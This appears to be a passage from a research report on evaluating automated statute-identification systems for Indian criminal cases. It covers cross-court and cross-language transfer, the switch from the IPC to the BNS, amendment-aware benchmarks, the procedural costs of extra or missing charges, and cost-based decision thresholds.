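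The same approach would work for statutes, but a bail result can't replace a test on statutes. Bail is a single yes-or-no decision, whereas a new district may cite sections that were missing from the model's training data, or cite three sections where other districts cite one. Exploration Lab reports an F1 of 81% for its bail model, which is little evidence of how well any system would choose among 100 sections.

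### Swiss regions, languages and areas of law

The most detailed figures on transfer come from Switzerland. Niklaus, Stürmer and Chalkidis (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Cross-X Transfer for Legal Judgment Prediction*, used 85,000 decisions of the Federal Supreme Court in German, French and Italian. Their models predicted whether the court would approve an appeal at least in part, not which statutes applied, so the figures are only indirect evidence about statute identification.

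One court wrote all these decisions, and "region" means the part of the country the appeal came from. A drop between regions therefore can't be due to one court writing differently from another. It could still come from the mix of cases, the practice of the lower courts or the language.

About 80% of the appeals failed, so a program that always predicted failure would have a macro F1 of about 44%. That is the baseline for the scores in the table, which are all for XLM-R, a language model trained on many languages. The last column gives the model's score when it was trained on cases from the same group it was tested on.

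| Training cases | Test cases | Macro F1 | Trained on the test group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northwestern Switzerland | Zurich | 66.0% | 65.5% |
| Zurich | Ticino | 63.2% | 66.0% |
| Ticino | Zurich | 55.0% | 65.5% |
| French and Italian | German | 58.4% | 68.2% |
| German and Italian | French | 58.7% | 69.9% |
| German and French | Italian | 68.1% | 65.9% |
| Social law | Penal law | 69.0% | 84.5% |
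| Civil law | Penal law | 45.5% | 84.5% |
| Penal law | Public law | 40.8% | 56.4% |
| India | Switzerland | 49.3% | 71.3% |

Using a model from another region often did no harm. In six of the eight regions, at least one model trained on another region scored higher than the region's own model. (The paper's text gives the number as five, but its table shows six.) Some of the differences are tiny, such as half a point in Zurich, and the paper gives no margins of error for them.

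The amount of training data explains part of this. Ticino's model had 6,900 training texts, including machine translations, compared with 26,400 for Zurich's, and it did badly in every region except Ticino. A model trained on all the regions together, using translations and a lighter fine-tuning method called adapters, averaged 70.3% across regions, while the single-region models averaged between 56.1% and 64.1%. Niklaus and colleagues conclude that having more cases and languages mattered more than differences between regions.

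The all-region model was trained on cases from every region it was tested on, so its 70.3% does not measure performance in an unfamiliar region. The single-region models were tested on unfamiliar regions, but they had far less training data than a real system would have. The regional results include no model trained on seven regions and tested on the eighth, which would be the closest match to a system entering a new court.

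Niklaus and colleagues did run that kind of test for languages. Leaving out German or French lowered the score in that language by about 10 or 11 points. Leaving out Italian raised the Italian score by 2.2 points, because the model gained 57,000 German and French cases and lost only about 3,000 Italian ones. Many cases from elsewhere can apparently help a model more than a few local ones.

Models transferred worst between areas of law. The model trained on civil cases scored 45.5% on penal cases, about the same as the 44% a program would get by predicting failure every time, though that baseline is rough because the share of failed appeals may differ between areas. The penal model did no better on public law. The court assigns these areas to different chambers, whose judges may also write differently, but the 39-point drop between penal and civil training is hard to attribute to writing style.

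That result matters for statute identification because two courts can hear very different mixes of legal areas. Using a criminal-law system in a court that hears many cheque fraud cases and company disputes may be closer to a change of area than a change of region.

Niklaus and colleagues tested whether a model trained on one country's cases works on another's. They translated about 30,000 Indian Supreme Court cases into the three Swiss languages. A model trained only on these scored 49.3% on Swiss cases, which they call a clear failure. Adding the Indian cases to the Swiss training data raised the average score from 71.3% to 72.0%, and they attribute this gain mainly to having more cases.

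Foreign cases are less useful for identifying statutes than for predicting outcomes. "Approved" and "dismissed" mean much the same in Switzerland and India, but section 302 of the Indian Penal Code (IPC) has no Swiss counterpart with the same number and wording. Indian courts that apply the IPC all use the same sections, so a system should transfer between them more easily than these foreign results suggest.

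### From judgments to ordinary accounts

The shift is larger when a system trained on judgments is applied to a layperson's description. To measure this shift, Paul and colleagues built a second dataset for ILSIC, called ILSIC-Multi. It has two training sets covering the same 399 statutes. One contains the facts of 12,930 court cases, labelled with the statutes that the judgments cite. The other contains 5,793 questions from the legal forum, labelled with the statutes that lawyers named in their replies. The test set is 757 more forum questions.

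They fine-tuned Llama-3 on each training set. The average test question has 2.33 correct statutes, so the published precision and recall work out per question as follows:

| Training of Llama-3 | Correct statutes named | Wrong statutes named | Micro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 1.2 | 20.74% |
| Court facts | 0.5 | 2.5 | 19.95% |
| Court facts rewritten in lay style | 0.5 | 2.6 | 19.20% |
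| Forum questions | 0.9 | 2.1 | 32.39% |
| Court facts, then forum questions | 0.9 | 2.0 | 32.88% |

After training on nearly 13,000 court cases, Llama-3 scored slightly lower than it did untrained. It predicted almost twice as many statutes per question, but nearly all the additional ones were wrong. Training on forum questions instead, with fewer than half as many examples, raised its score by almost 12 points. Gemma-3, a somewhat larger model, followed the same pattern, scoring 25.59% untrained, 23.10% after training on court cases and 34.76% after training on forum questions.

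Training only on court cases raised Llama-3's macro F1 on lay questions from 5.64% to 6.52%, a small gain for so much data. Paul and colleagues call this training "completely ineffective", which slightly overstates the result. Training on court cases before the forum questions added only half a point for Llama-3 and nothing for Gemma-3.

#### Why the court cases did not help

Paul and colleagues blame the difference in language between the court facts and the forum questions. The court facts average 711 words, compared with 185 for the questions. They are also harder to read, requiring about 12 years of schooling by a standard readability formula, while the questions require about nine.

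Their own experiment casts doubt on this explanation. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the court facts as if a layperson were describing the problem and asking for advice online. If language were the main obstacle, training on the rewritten texts should have helped, but it lowered Llama-3's score by 0.75 points and Gemma-3's by 1.74 compared with training on the original court facts.

Paul and colleagues suggest that the rewritten texts failed to capture how laypeople write. This is possible, because GPT-4o-mini was prompted to include "all relevant facts and details", whereas real people leave out facts a lawyer would want and include others that don't matter.

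But rewriting also left the labels and the mix of cases unchanged. About two-thirds of the questions in the larger ILSIC test set concern family or property law, and the proportion is probably different among the court cases. Paul and colleagues used the same list of statutes for both training sets, but they do not report matching how often each statute occurs.

The labels differ even more, as one pair of texts from the paper shows. Both texts have section 427 of the IPC among their labels. That section punishes mischief, meaning deliberate damage to property, above a small sum. The court text is the insurance claim after a road accident, and it mentions the penal sections only because the police had registered a case against the other driver.

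In the forum question, a retired man in Bangalore wants to build a rooftop greenhouse. He paid a contractor two cheques of 50,000 rupees, then the work stopped and the contractor no longer answered his phone. He wants the people who took his money punished. Nothing in his account suggests damage to property, and section 420, on cheating, would fit much better than section 427. A model that learned from the accident to connect section 427 with damaged vehicles would have no basis for predicting it here, even if the accident were rewritten in simpler words.

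The experiment can't separate the effects of language, case mix and labels. Researchers could separate them by asking the same lawyers to label both kinds of text and then choosing cases so that each statute occurs equally often in both.

#### What this means for police tools

This shift matters most for the tools that Indian police are trying out, because they start from a complaint. A complaint dictated at a police station is probably closer to a forum question than to a judge's statement of facts, because the speaker doesn't know which details matter in law and no court has yet decided what happened. A tool trained on judgments, which are free and plentiful, could get a respectable score on ILSI and still do no better on complaints than an untrained model.

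An alternative is to use a stronger general model without training it on judgments. GPT-4.1, with no fine-tuning, scored 33.95% on the same 757 questions, about the same as the small models trained on forum data. Newer models may do better, but this score shows that avoiding the mismatch isn't enough to make the answers reliable.

Forum questions are only a stand-in for police complaints. They are in English, they come from people with internet access, and many ask about divorce or inheritance, which the police would not register as offences. ILSIC includes no police complaints, so accuracy could fall by more or less than these figures suggest when a system is given a complaint instead of a judgment.

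## When the law itself changes

A system trained on judgments from Delhi may struggle with the way a court in Chennai writes, but the IPC section for murder is the same in both cities. When parliament changes the law, the same facts, word for word, can require a different answer. Computer scientists call the first problem covariate shift, where the inputs change, and the second concept drift, where the correct answer for a given input changes. Training on cases from more courts can reduce covariate shift, but it doesn't help with concept drift if the cases predate the change, because their labels all follow the old law.

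### From the IPC to the BNS

The BNS replaced the IPC on 1 July 2024. It keeps most of the old offences, according to PRS Legislative Research's summary of the bill, *The Bharatiya Nyaya Sanhita, 2023*. But it rearranges them into 358 sections, down from more than 500, and many old section numbers now refer to unrelated offences.

| Offence | IPC | BNS | What the old number means in the BNS |
|---|---|---|---|
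| Murder | 302 | 103(1) | Wounding religious feelings |
| Culpable homicide | 304 | 105 | Snatching |
| Rioting | 147 | 191(2) | Waging war against the Government of India |
| Cheating to obtain property | 420 | 318(4) | No such section |
| Sedition | 124A | None (152 is closest) | No such section |

The PROSLEX experts labelled the Bhimanna killing with sections 147 and 302. If a reader took these as BNS section numbers, three farmers would appear to be accused of waging war and wounding religious feelings.

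The simplest change is a new section number for essentially the same offence, as with murder. In July 2025, police in Navi Mumbai arrested a man for allegedly killing the husband of a woman who had rejected him. They booked him under BNS sections 103(1), for murder, and 238, for destroying evidence, according to NDTV's *Bharatiya Nyaya Sanhita* news page. For a killing in early June 2024, the equivalent IPC sections would have been 302 and 201.

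The offence of sedition changed in substance. Section 124A of the IPC punished exciting hatred, contempt or disaffection towards the government, while Section 152 of the BNS punishes acts such as exciting secession or armed rebellion, or endangering India's unity. A speech that stirs up contempt for the government could match the wording of the old section but not the new one.

### The date of the act

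The BNS does not apply to earlier crimes. Article 20 of the Indian Constitution allows a conviction only under a law in force when the accused acted, and section 358 of the BNS preserves liability for earlier offences under the IPC. *Litigation 2025* (Luthra, Khazanchi and Hashmi, 2025) describes a Telangana government memorandum that applies the BNS only where both the crime and its registration fall on or after 1 July 2024. A murder registered on 2 July 2024 would therefore fall under section 302 of the IPC if committed on 30 June, but under section 103 of the BNS if committed on 1 July.

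A system therefore needs both codes and the date of the act. It can't use the current date instead, because people report some crimes years later and trials last for years. Outlook India's *Police Struggle With New Code, Supreme Court Raises Fresh Questions* (2025) found courts handling pending IPC cases alongside new BNS ones a year after the change.

Finding the right date can also be difficult. A complaint may mention the attack, the victim's death, an earlier quarrel and the visit to the police station, which all happened on different days. Cruelty to a wife may continue from 2023 to 2025, so that some acts fall under the old code and others under the new one. If the system can't tell when something happened, it should prompt the user for the date.

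### What a conversion table can repair

The InLegalBERT classifier can predict only its 100 IPC sections, so it cannot predict section 103 of the BNS even when the facts clearly describe a murder. Developers would have to retrain it on cases with BNS labels.

Those cases will take time to accumulate. ILSI's cases come from the Supreme Court and the High Courts, which hear many criminal cases only on appeal. Bhimanna's first appeal ended more than four years after the killing, and his final appeal nearly 13 years after. PROSLEX, which Adhikary and colleagues published two years after the change, still uses only IPC labels. Early police records may also be a poor source of labels. Officers told Outlook India that replacing familiar IPC sections with BNS provisions was still derailing investigations, and one said their minds "go to the IPC section numbers".

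An easier fix is to keep the old classifier and convert its answers using a table of old and new section numbers. This works for provisions that changed little except in number. For example, section 302 becomes 103(1), and section 34 (common intention) becomes 3(5). The conversion should apply only to acts committed on or after 1 July 2024.

The table is less useful where the new code draws a distinction that the old one did not. If a thief grabs a gold chain from a woman's neck and runs, a classifier might assign section 379 of the IPC, on theft, which the table converts to section 303(2) of the BNS. But the BNS has a separate offence of snatching, in section 304, and the old label does not show whether the thief grabbed the chain or took it from a drawer. Similarly, for murder, section 103(2) now covers killings by a group of five or more people on grounds such as caste or language, so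 choosing between 103(1) and 103(2) requires going back to the facts.

Other new offences, including terrorism and organised crime, have no single IPC section to convert from. A conversion table also carries over every mistake the classifier makes, so a wrong prediction of attempted murder is still wrong under its new section number.

Each section number also needs the name of its code, because "302" alone could now refer to either code. *IPC to BNS Conversion Table 2026*, published by the law-training firm LawSikho, describes a young advocate who cited only "Section 302" in a bail application for a murder case, but it doesn't identify the case.

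Some developers have already tried the conversion approach. Pereira (2025), a student project in Mumbai, combined a rule-based IPC–BNS mapping with artificial BNS cases. If developers make test cases by renumbering old ones, the test will contain no snatching cases, so the conversion table will look more accurate than it is. A search for tests on BNS sections found no published accuracy figures for real case facts, so the best evidence on changed laws comes from other countries.

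### Whether predictions follow an amendment

Developers can test a system on a new law before any court has applied it. *LawShift* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2025) divides each article of law into six parts: who acts, what they do, whom or what they act on, the outward conditions, the mental conditions and the sentence. It then defines 31 types of revision, such as widening the offence, adding a condition or changing the prison term.

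Newly revised laws often lack reliable labels, so the test compares a model's predictions before and after the revision. For example, if an amendment adds a condition that the facts do not meet, the model should no longer predict that offence. If the amendment is irrelevant to the facts, the prediction should stay the same.

The five models did well when the answer should stay the same and badly when it should change. Their success on the unchanged answers is weak evidence of understanding, because a model that ignored every amendment would also get those right. Large language models adapted better than the others only when the revision changed the sentence. All the models did better when a change was explicit than when different wording implied it, so Han and colleagues suspected that the models were matching keywords.

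### Amendments after the training cutoff

A language model learns from text collected up to a cutoff date, so it cannot have learned of later amendments. Prior, Schultz and Grabmair tested this effect in *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) with 115 questions about German provisions that changed after 1 November 2024.

In one question, a landlord gives a tenant notice in February 2025, and the tenant objects by email. Until the end of 2024, such an objection had to be in writing and signed, but since 1 January 2025 an email has been enough. A model trained only on the older rule will decide in the landlord's favor.

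Gemini 3 Pro Preview wrote the questions from dated versions of the statutes. Two senior law students and a qualified lawyer then checked them and accepted 312 of 697 questions across this test and two related ones. Another Gemini model marked the answers from 0 to 1 on four criteria. The percentages below are the shares of answers with a perfect mark.

| Model and sources | Outcome | Provisions | Version | Reasoning | Refusals |
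|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.1, none | 40.0% | 3.5% | 13.9% | 0% | 0 |
| ChatGPT-5.1, web search | 47.0% | 3.5% | 16.5% | 3.5% | 0 |
| ChatGPT-5.1, dated statutes | 83.5% | 47.0% | 74.8% | 49.6% | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, none | 24.3% | 0% | 5.2% | 0% | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, web search | 63.5% | 19.1% | 55.7% | 17.4% | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, dated statutes | 87.0% | 49.6% | 70.4% | 51.3% | 0 |

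ChatGPT-5.1 scored 0% for reasoning because none of its answers had fully correct reasoning, but some earned partial credit, and its average reasoning mark was about 0.2. Its 40% for outcomes overstates its ability, because many questions have only two possible answers and guessing would be right about half the time on those. Scoring below half makes sense if the model usually applied the old rule, because the researchers chose questions on which that rule gives the wrong answer.

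The refusal counts are harder to interpret. The prompt told the models to rely only on the legal texts supplied and to refuse if the information was insufficient. In the setting without sources, a model that followed the prompt strictly would have refused all 115 questions. ChatGPT-5.1 answered every one, which at least shows that such an instruction is no safeguard against outdated law. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, a 2026 audit, found a similar weakness in three assistants on amended Indian contract law.

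#### Supplying the law by date

The most successful remedy was to give the model the statute as it stood on the relevant date. A program found the date in the question and discarded every version of the law not in force then. The model named the statute likely to apply, and a search returned the provisions closest in meaning to the question. In a variant, the model chose provisions from the statute's table of contents instead. The two methods did about equally well. Accuracy fell substantially when Prior and colleagues removed the date filter on a subset of questions.

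Web search was less reliable than choosing from the dated table of contents, especially for older law. In the related tests, the facts predated an amendment, so the old version applied. In one, a police officer ordered a blood sample without a judge in March 2017, five months before the law began to allow this for drink-driving. On the 113 questions that depended on a single provision, Claude Opus 4.5 reached the right outcome 35.4% of the time without sources, 63.7% with web search and 81.4% when it chose from the dated table of contents. With web search, the models scored 0.20 to 0.24 points higher, out of 1, on facts from late 2014 onwards than on earlier ones. The other settings showed no significant difference.

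The same design would suit India, but identifying the section would remain difficult. Even with dated statutes, fewer than half of the answers on post-cutoff amendments got a perfect mark for provisions. The automated marker also agreed least with a human expert on this criterion. A spoken complaint may not give a clear date, as the German questions do. Simple similarity searches of the IPC also did very badly on ILSI.

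### Choosing between two known versions

A model may know both versions of a law and still choose the wrong one. Huang, Zhou and colleagues studied this in *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026), using 51,956 Chinese civil judgments from 2022 to 2024. Half applied the Civil Code that took effect in 2021, and half applied the laws it had replaced, because the events happened before then. Models received the facts and the plaintiff's claims and had to name the provisions that applied. The score was the Jaccard overlap with the court's list, and a provision counted only if the model also chose the right version.

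All nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored above 0.70 on cases under the new code and below 0.25 on cases under the old laws. Depending on the model, 69% to 94% of errors came from applying the new code to an old-law case. A test using mostly recent events would hide this. A model that scored 0.80 on new-law cases and 0.10 on old-law cases would average 0.73 in a court where nine in ten cases fell under the new law.

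The models made these errors even though they could usually identify which statute a provision came from (88% to 100% correct) and answer questions about when the new code applies (all above 80%). Huang and colleagues then added a general reminder to consider the timing of events and whether a law applies retroactively. With the reminder, GPT-5.4's score on old-law cases rose from 0.24 to 0.42 at high reasoning effort, but Claude Opus 4.6's rose only from 0.01 to 0.11 at its maximum effort. A reminder therefore cannot replace supplying the right text.

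In India, language models might instead prefer the older code, the IPC, because they have far more IPC judgments than BNS ones to learn from. An Indian tool could default to either code, so developers need to test it on conduct from before and after 1 July 2024, when the BNS replaced the IPC.

A date filter can determine which law applies in most Indian criminal cases, but not in every dispute in other fields. China's rules sometimes apply the new Civil Code to earlier events, for example to fill a gap in the old law. A system that only compared dates would get those exceptions wrong.

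### The right section in the wrong version

Amendments often leave the section number unchanged. In *NitiBench+*, Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot (2026) checked 156,650 decisions of four Thai courts and found that 50.7% cite law that has since been amended or repealed.

In one case, a woman died with no spouse, children or parents, and her sister claimed a lump sum from the Social Security Fund. The Supreme Court rejected the claim in 2014 because the section did not list siblings among the heirs. A 2015 amendment added siblings under the same section number, so a model using today's text will predict that the sister gets the money.

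To measure the effect, the researchers gave 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download, the correct sections for 1,670 cases. They varied only whether the models received the current text or the text in force on the date of the decision. Three language models marked the answers from 0 to 10 using the Thai Bar Council's marking scheme.

| What happened to the cited law | Cases | Points lost by reading the current text |
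|---|---|---|
| No change | 487 | 0.01 |
| New wording, same rule | 331 | 0.00 |
| New rule | 428 | 0.45 |
| Repealed | 424 | 0.79 |

The losses are modest on a ten-point scale, partly because many of these models applied even the correct text poorly. Muse Glimmer, the best of the 13, lost 1.35 points on repealed law. The version of the law affected the explanation more than the result. For repealed law, the share of answers that agreed with the court rose only from 53.9% to 58.4% with the right version.

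The more worrying result for statute identification is that the usual score barely reflects the error. When the rule had changed, using the current text lowered citation F1 by only 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, because the models still cited the right section numbers. Indian datasets have the same problem. Parliament widened the definition of rape in 2013, but the punishment stayed in section 376 of the IPC, so a "376" label can rest on either definition, and a system can get full credit while relying on the wrong one.

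Akarajaradwong and colleagues also tested 33 models, including much newer commercial ones, on 500 of the cases. Invented citations had almost disappeared from the best models. For example, all 6,157 sections that Claude Fable 5.1 cited from memory existed. But the models still had difficulty naming the same sections as the court. Among models given a tool that searched only the law in force, GPT-6.1 Sol had the highest citation F1, at 0.66. The commercial models found 69% to 88% of the court's sections, but only 36% to 61% of the sections they cited were on the court's list.

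An Indian version of this test would need to select the law by the date of the offence. *NitiBench+* selects the law in force when the court decided the case, which is the wrong rule for choosing between the IPC and the BNS. If a court in 2026 tries someone for a murder committed in May 2024, a search limited to the law in force on the day of judgment would return section 103 of the BNS, but the correct section would still be section 302 of the IPC.

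## What a wrong or missing statute costs

F1 scores count a missing section and an extra one as equally bad. In a criminal case, the two errors harm different people, and the harm depends on how soon someone corrects them. For example, if a man hits his neighbour with a stick during a quarrel and means only to hurt him, section 323 of the IPC (causing hurt) is enough, and adding section 307 (attempted murder) is an error. If the man meant to kill his neighbour, leaving out section 307 is a serious omission.

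India's code of criminal procedure sets the rules for correcting such errors. A new code, the Bharatiya Nagarik Suraksha Sanhita (BNSS), replaced the old one on 1 July 2024 but kept nearly the same wording for the provisions on charges, under new numbers.

### From the FIR to bail

For causing hurt alone, the police need a warrant to arrest the man and a magistrate's order to investigate, and he has a right to bail. For attempted murder under section 307, they can arrest him without a warrant, and a court decides whether to grant him bail. Wrongly adding section 307 can therefore put him in jail over an offence with a maximum sentence of one year. If the officer wrongly leaves it out, the police may not investigate at all, and the attacker stays free to threaten the victim or witnesses.

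An extra section can also count against the accused when a court decides on bail before arrest. In *Sumit v. State of U.P. and Another* (2026), the Supreme Court of India quoted a ruling that the gravity of the offence is an important factor in that decision. An officer who names a grave offence doesn't have to make an arrest, and the court repeated an earlier warning that routine arrests can do "incalculable harm" to a person's reputation and self-esteem.

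The police can correct the sections they listed when they file the charge-sheet. By then, the accused may already have spent time in jail because of a section that is dropped, and adding a missing section can send someone on bail back to jail. The judges in *Sumit* cited a case in which the FIR listed abetment of suicide and cruelty to a wife, and the charge-sheet later listed murder. After such a change, the accused can no longer rely on the earlier bail, and a court must consider bail again. The police still need an order from the court that granted bail before they can rearrest the accused.

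A judgment in the Kerala Law Academy's online library concerns a man who already had bail when the charge-sheet added section 307. Fearing custody, he asked a sessions court for protection from arrest. The court refused, and he took his request to a higher court.

Once the case reaches a magistrate, the sections also determine the procedure. A possible sentence of more than two years makes it a "warrant-case", according to Solvify Tech's *The Bharatiya Nagarik Suraksha Sanhita, 2023* (2023). In a warrant-case, the magistrate can order an arrest instead of sending a summons, according to the text on India Code, the government's legislation website. Only a Court of Session can try attempted murder (section 307), so the magistrate must send the case there. The accused stays in custody until the trial ends unless he gets bail. The transfer alone can take 90 days, or longer with an extension.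 Wrongly adding section 307 therefore sends a case that the magistrate could have finished to a higher court and makes it longer. If the section is missing, an attempted murder stays with a magistrate, whose sentencing powers are limited.

### Framing and altering the charge

The charge must name the law and the section. Under section 234 of the BNSS, making a charge amounts to stating that the act met every legal condition of the offence. If the charge includes section 307, the man with the stick has to answer a claim that he tried to kill, even if the evidence for it is weak.

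If the charge omits section 307, the court generally can't convict the accused of it, however strong the evidence. But it can usually convict of a lesser offence contained in the one charged, which is how the Supreme Court could replace murder with section 304 in Bhimanna. Prosecutors, and anyone building a tool for them, therefore have a reason to name the more serious offence when in doubt, even though this disadvantages the accused.

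The main remedy is section 216 of the old code, now section 239, which lets a court add or alter a charge at any time before it pronounces judgment. The court must read and explain the change to the accused. If continuing at once would harm either side's case, the court can adjourn or order a new trial. Both sides can recall witnesses, unless the court finds that the only purpose is to harass someone or cause delay. If the new charge needs official permission to prosecute, the case stops until the prosecution has it.

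In *Dr Nallapareddy Sridhar Reddy v The State of Andhra Pradesh & Ors*, Chandrachud (2020) reviewed the Supreme Court's decisions on a court's power to alter or add charges. A court can use this power even after arguments have ended, provided the material before it is directly linked to the elements of the new offence. Only the court has this power, so a prosecutor or victim can point out an omission but has no right to have the charge changed.

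The police can't alter a charge either. Verdictum, a legal news site, reports a 2025 case from Andhra Pradesh in which an investigating officer wrote the altered charges into his own petition. The High Court found this surprising and set aside the challenged order. Police software could therefore help an officer correct a charge-sheet, but once the court has framed the charge, only the court can change it.

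### Errors that reach an appeal

After judgment, an error in the charge, or even the absence of a charge, invalidates a conviction only if it caused "a failure of justice", according to Indian Kanoon's *Section 510 in Bharatiya Nagarik Suraksha Sanhita, 2023* (2023). If it did, the appeal court can order a proper charge and a new trial. The rule was previously in section 464 of the old code.

Two examples in section 238 of the BNSS illustrate the test. In one, the charge gives the wrong victim and date for a murder, but the accused faces only one murder allegation and has heard all the evidence about it. He is not misled, so the error doesn't matter. In the other, there were two murders on consecutive days. The charge names one victim, but the court tries the accused for killing the other. He has brought witnesses for the murder named in the charge, so he has been misled and the error matters.

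*Willie (William) Slaney vs The State Of Madhya Pradesh* (Bose, 1955) is the leading case, and it involved the same sections as Bhimanna. William Slaney and his brother went to a house where a man then died. The prosecution charged both brothers under section 302 with section 34, alleging that they had planned the murder together. The trial court acquitted the brother but convicted William of murder under section 302 alone, without a separate charge. All five judges held that the missing charge had not harmed him, since he knew he was on trial for the killing. They reduced the conviction to section 304, but only because the killing did not amount to murder.

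The judges disagreed about more serious omissions. Bose and the acting chief justice thought that even having no charge at all could be harmless if the accused knew what he had to answer. The other three thought that some failures make a conviction invalid without proof of harm. Two of them gave the example of a conviction for an offence totally different from the one charged.

Errors made before the trial are even less likely to undo a conviction. Tax Management India's *Finding or sentence when reversible by reason of error, omission or irregularity* (2023) reproduces Section 511, which covers mistakes in complaints, summonses and warrants and again allows a reversal only if the mistake caused a failure of justice. An accused who spent months in custody because of an extra section in the FIR will therefore rarely win an appeal on that ground if the trial was fair.

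### Courts that supply the law themselves

A wrong statute should do less harm where judges follow the principle *jura novit curia*, "the court knows the law", under which the parties describe what happened and the judges decide which law applies. Indian criminal courts also choose the applicable law when they alter a charge, but they must give the accused a chance to respond, because he faces punishment under the new section.

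In *Radomilja and Others v. Croatia* (2018), the European Court of Human Rights explained how the principle works in its own cases. A complaint consists of factual allegations and legal arguments. The legal arguments do not bind the Court, so it can examine the same facts under another article. If a prisoner describes a beating by guards but cites the article on private life, the judges can examine the beating under the ban on torture and inhuman treatment.

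Judges at the European Court of Human Rights can't decide a complaint that the applicant never made. LawEuro's *Jurisdiction and admissibility. Admissibility (Articles 34 and 35)* links this limit to the rule that a judge may not go beyond the parties' request. The limit is hard to define. In an opinion reproduced by Lexploria, one judge asked what a "complaint" is and how far the Court can recharacterise it. *Jura Novit Curia and the European Court of Human Rights*, an academic study of the principle that the court knows the law, finds that the Court has used the principle more often over a ten-year period and calls its role potentially controversial.

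In *Grosam* (2023), the Court's Grand Chamber warned that applicants can't rely on the facts alone and must indicate which act or omission violated their rights (Strasbourg Observers, 2023). A tool that suggests the wrong article to the prisoner may therefore do little harm if he still complains about the beating, but if it leads him to leave the beating out, the judges may be unable to help.

### Late corrections and people without lawyers

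A court can correct an error only after someone notices it, which can take years. The case Chandrachud decided began with an FIR in March 2011 about a family's demands for money and land. A second charge-sheet, in April 2013, added sections 406 (criminal breach of trust) and 420 (cheating). The court staff kept it in a separate bundle, and the trial judge framed the charges without seeing it.

The prosecutor did not ask for the two sections until February 2017, on the day the court reserved its judgment. The trial judge added them, but the High Court cancelled the addition on procedural grounds. The trial judge then decided that the facts did not support the sections, and in 2019 the High Court ordered him to add them. The dispute was still before the Supreme Court in January 2020, almost nine years after the FIR. A filing mistake caused this omission, but a statute tool's omission could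 go uncorrected for just as long if everyone relied on the tool's list.

Extra sections can stay in a case even longer. Singh (2025) concerns an appeal in a case that police in Lucknow registered in 2010. The charges were rioting, causing hurt and an offence under a law that protects India's most disadvantaged castes and tribes. A magistrate could normally have tried the first two charges, but the third sent the case to a special judge. In November 2024, 14 years after registration, that judge refused an application to alter the charge.

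People without lawyers are less likely to get a wrong or missing section corrected. An accused has to realise that a section doesn't fit, or know to ask for a witness to be recalled after the charge changes. Under section 511, appeal courts must also consider whether someone could and should have objected earlier, which favours defendants whose lawyers spotted the problem. Victims are at a further disadvantage when a section is missing. Under section 230 of the BNSS, the magistrate must give the accused free copies of the police report and witness statements, but victims are entitled to them only if they have an advocate.

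### A threshold based on costs

A developer can take these costs into account when setting a system's threshold. Let $p$ be the probability that a section applies, $C_x$ the cost of an extra section and $C_m$ the cost of a missing one. If the system reports the section, it will be wrong with probability $1-p$, so the expected cost is $(1-p)C_x$. If it leaves the section out, the expected cost is $pC_m$. Reporting is cheaper when

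$$(1-p)\,C_x < p\,C_m, \quad\text{or}\quad p > \frac{C_x}{C_x + C_m}.$$

If missing a section is nine times as harmful as listing an extra one, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1. A section with a 20% chance of applying should be listed, because the expected harm is 0.8 if it is listed and 1.8 if it is omitted, counting the harm of an extra section as 1. If an extra section is three times as harmful as a miss, the threshold rises to 0.75 and the same section should be omitted.

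The ratio is a legal and moral choice, since most extra sections harm the accused and many missing ones harm the victim. It also depends on how people use the tool. If the output goes straight into an FIR, an extra section 307 can lead to an arrest, which calls for a high threshold. On a defence lawyer's checklist, the same section only takes a minute to read, so a low threshold makes sense. Different sections can also have different thresholds, because wrongly adding "causing hurt" does less damage than wrongly adding "attempted murder".

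The formula counts every extra section as equally harmful. In practice, the twentieth wrong suggestion may do more harm than the first if the list becomes too long for reviewers to read properly.

A threshold of 0.1 also works only if the system's scores are calibrated, so that about 10 of every 100 sections with a score of 0.1 apply. Suppose a miss is nine times as bad as an extra section. Reporting those 100 sections then produces 90 extras, and omitting them produces ten misses, which are equally bad, so 0.1 is the break-even point. If only two of the 100 apply, reporting them produces 98 extras, while omitting them produces two misses, which are as bad as 18 extras, so a threshold of 0.1 would be a bad choice.

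### LeSICiN's two settings

Paul and colleagues published results for LeSICiN at two thresholds. At the usual 0.65, precision was 27.9% and recall 31.3%. At 0.3, precision fell to 12.0% and recall rose to 69.4%. An average test case has 3.78 correct sections, so we can roughly convert these figures into sections per case. The conversion is only illustrative, because the published figures are macro averages and the real numbers per case could be quite different.

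The lower rows of the table give the total cost per case, counting each extra section as 1. The no-suggestions column assumes that nobody else supplies the missing sections.

| Per case | No suggestions | Threshold 0.65 | Threshold 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sections suggested | 0 | 4.2 | 21.9 |
| Correct sections found | 0 | 1.2 | 2.6 |
| Extra sections | 0 | 3.1 | 19.3 |
| Missed sections | 3.8 | 2.6 | 1.2 |
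| Cost if a miss counts as 1 | 3.8 | 5.7 | 20.4 |
| Cost if a miss counts as 9 | 34.0 | 26.4 | 29.7 |
| Cost if a miss counts as 20 | 75.6 | 55.0 | 42.4 |

If missing a correct section and adding a wrong one are equally harmful, LeSICiN does more harm than good at either threshold. If a miss is nine times as harmful as a wrong section, the higher threshold is slightly better. The lower threshold adds about 16 wrong sections for every 1.4 correct ones, so it is better only if a miss is more than about 11 times as harmful.

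That result seems to conflict with the formula, which gives a threshold of 0.1 at nine to one, so 0.3 should do better than 0.65. This is probably because LeSICiN's scores are not calibrated probabilities. Lowering the threshold from 0.65 to 0.3 adds about 17.6 suggestions, and on these rough figures only 8% of them are correct. If the scores were calibrated, between 30% and 65% would be correct.

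LeSICiN's extra penalty for missing rare sections makes inflated scores likely. The weight $w$ on that penalty runs from 1 for the most-cited section to 10 for the rarest. For a single score trained in this way, the value that minimises the average penalty is

$$q = \frac{wp}{wp + 1 - p}.$$

If a rare section with a weight of 10 has a 10% chance of applying, it should get a score of about 0.53. The most common section, with a weight of 1, should get 0.10 for the same chance. These would also be the ideal cut-offs if missing a section were nine times as bad as wrongly adding one. LeSICiN combines two scores, so its actual outputs will differ from these values, but the same score can still mean different probabilities for different sections. A developer would therefore need to convert the scores into probabilities, and confirm the conversion with calibration tests, before applying a single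 threshold to all 100 sections.

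## What an evaluation must show before use

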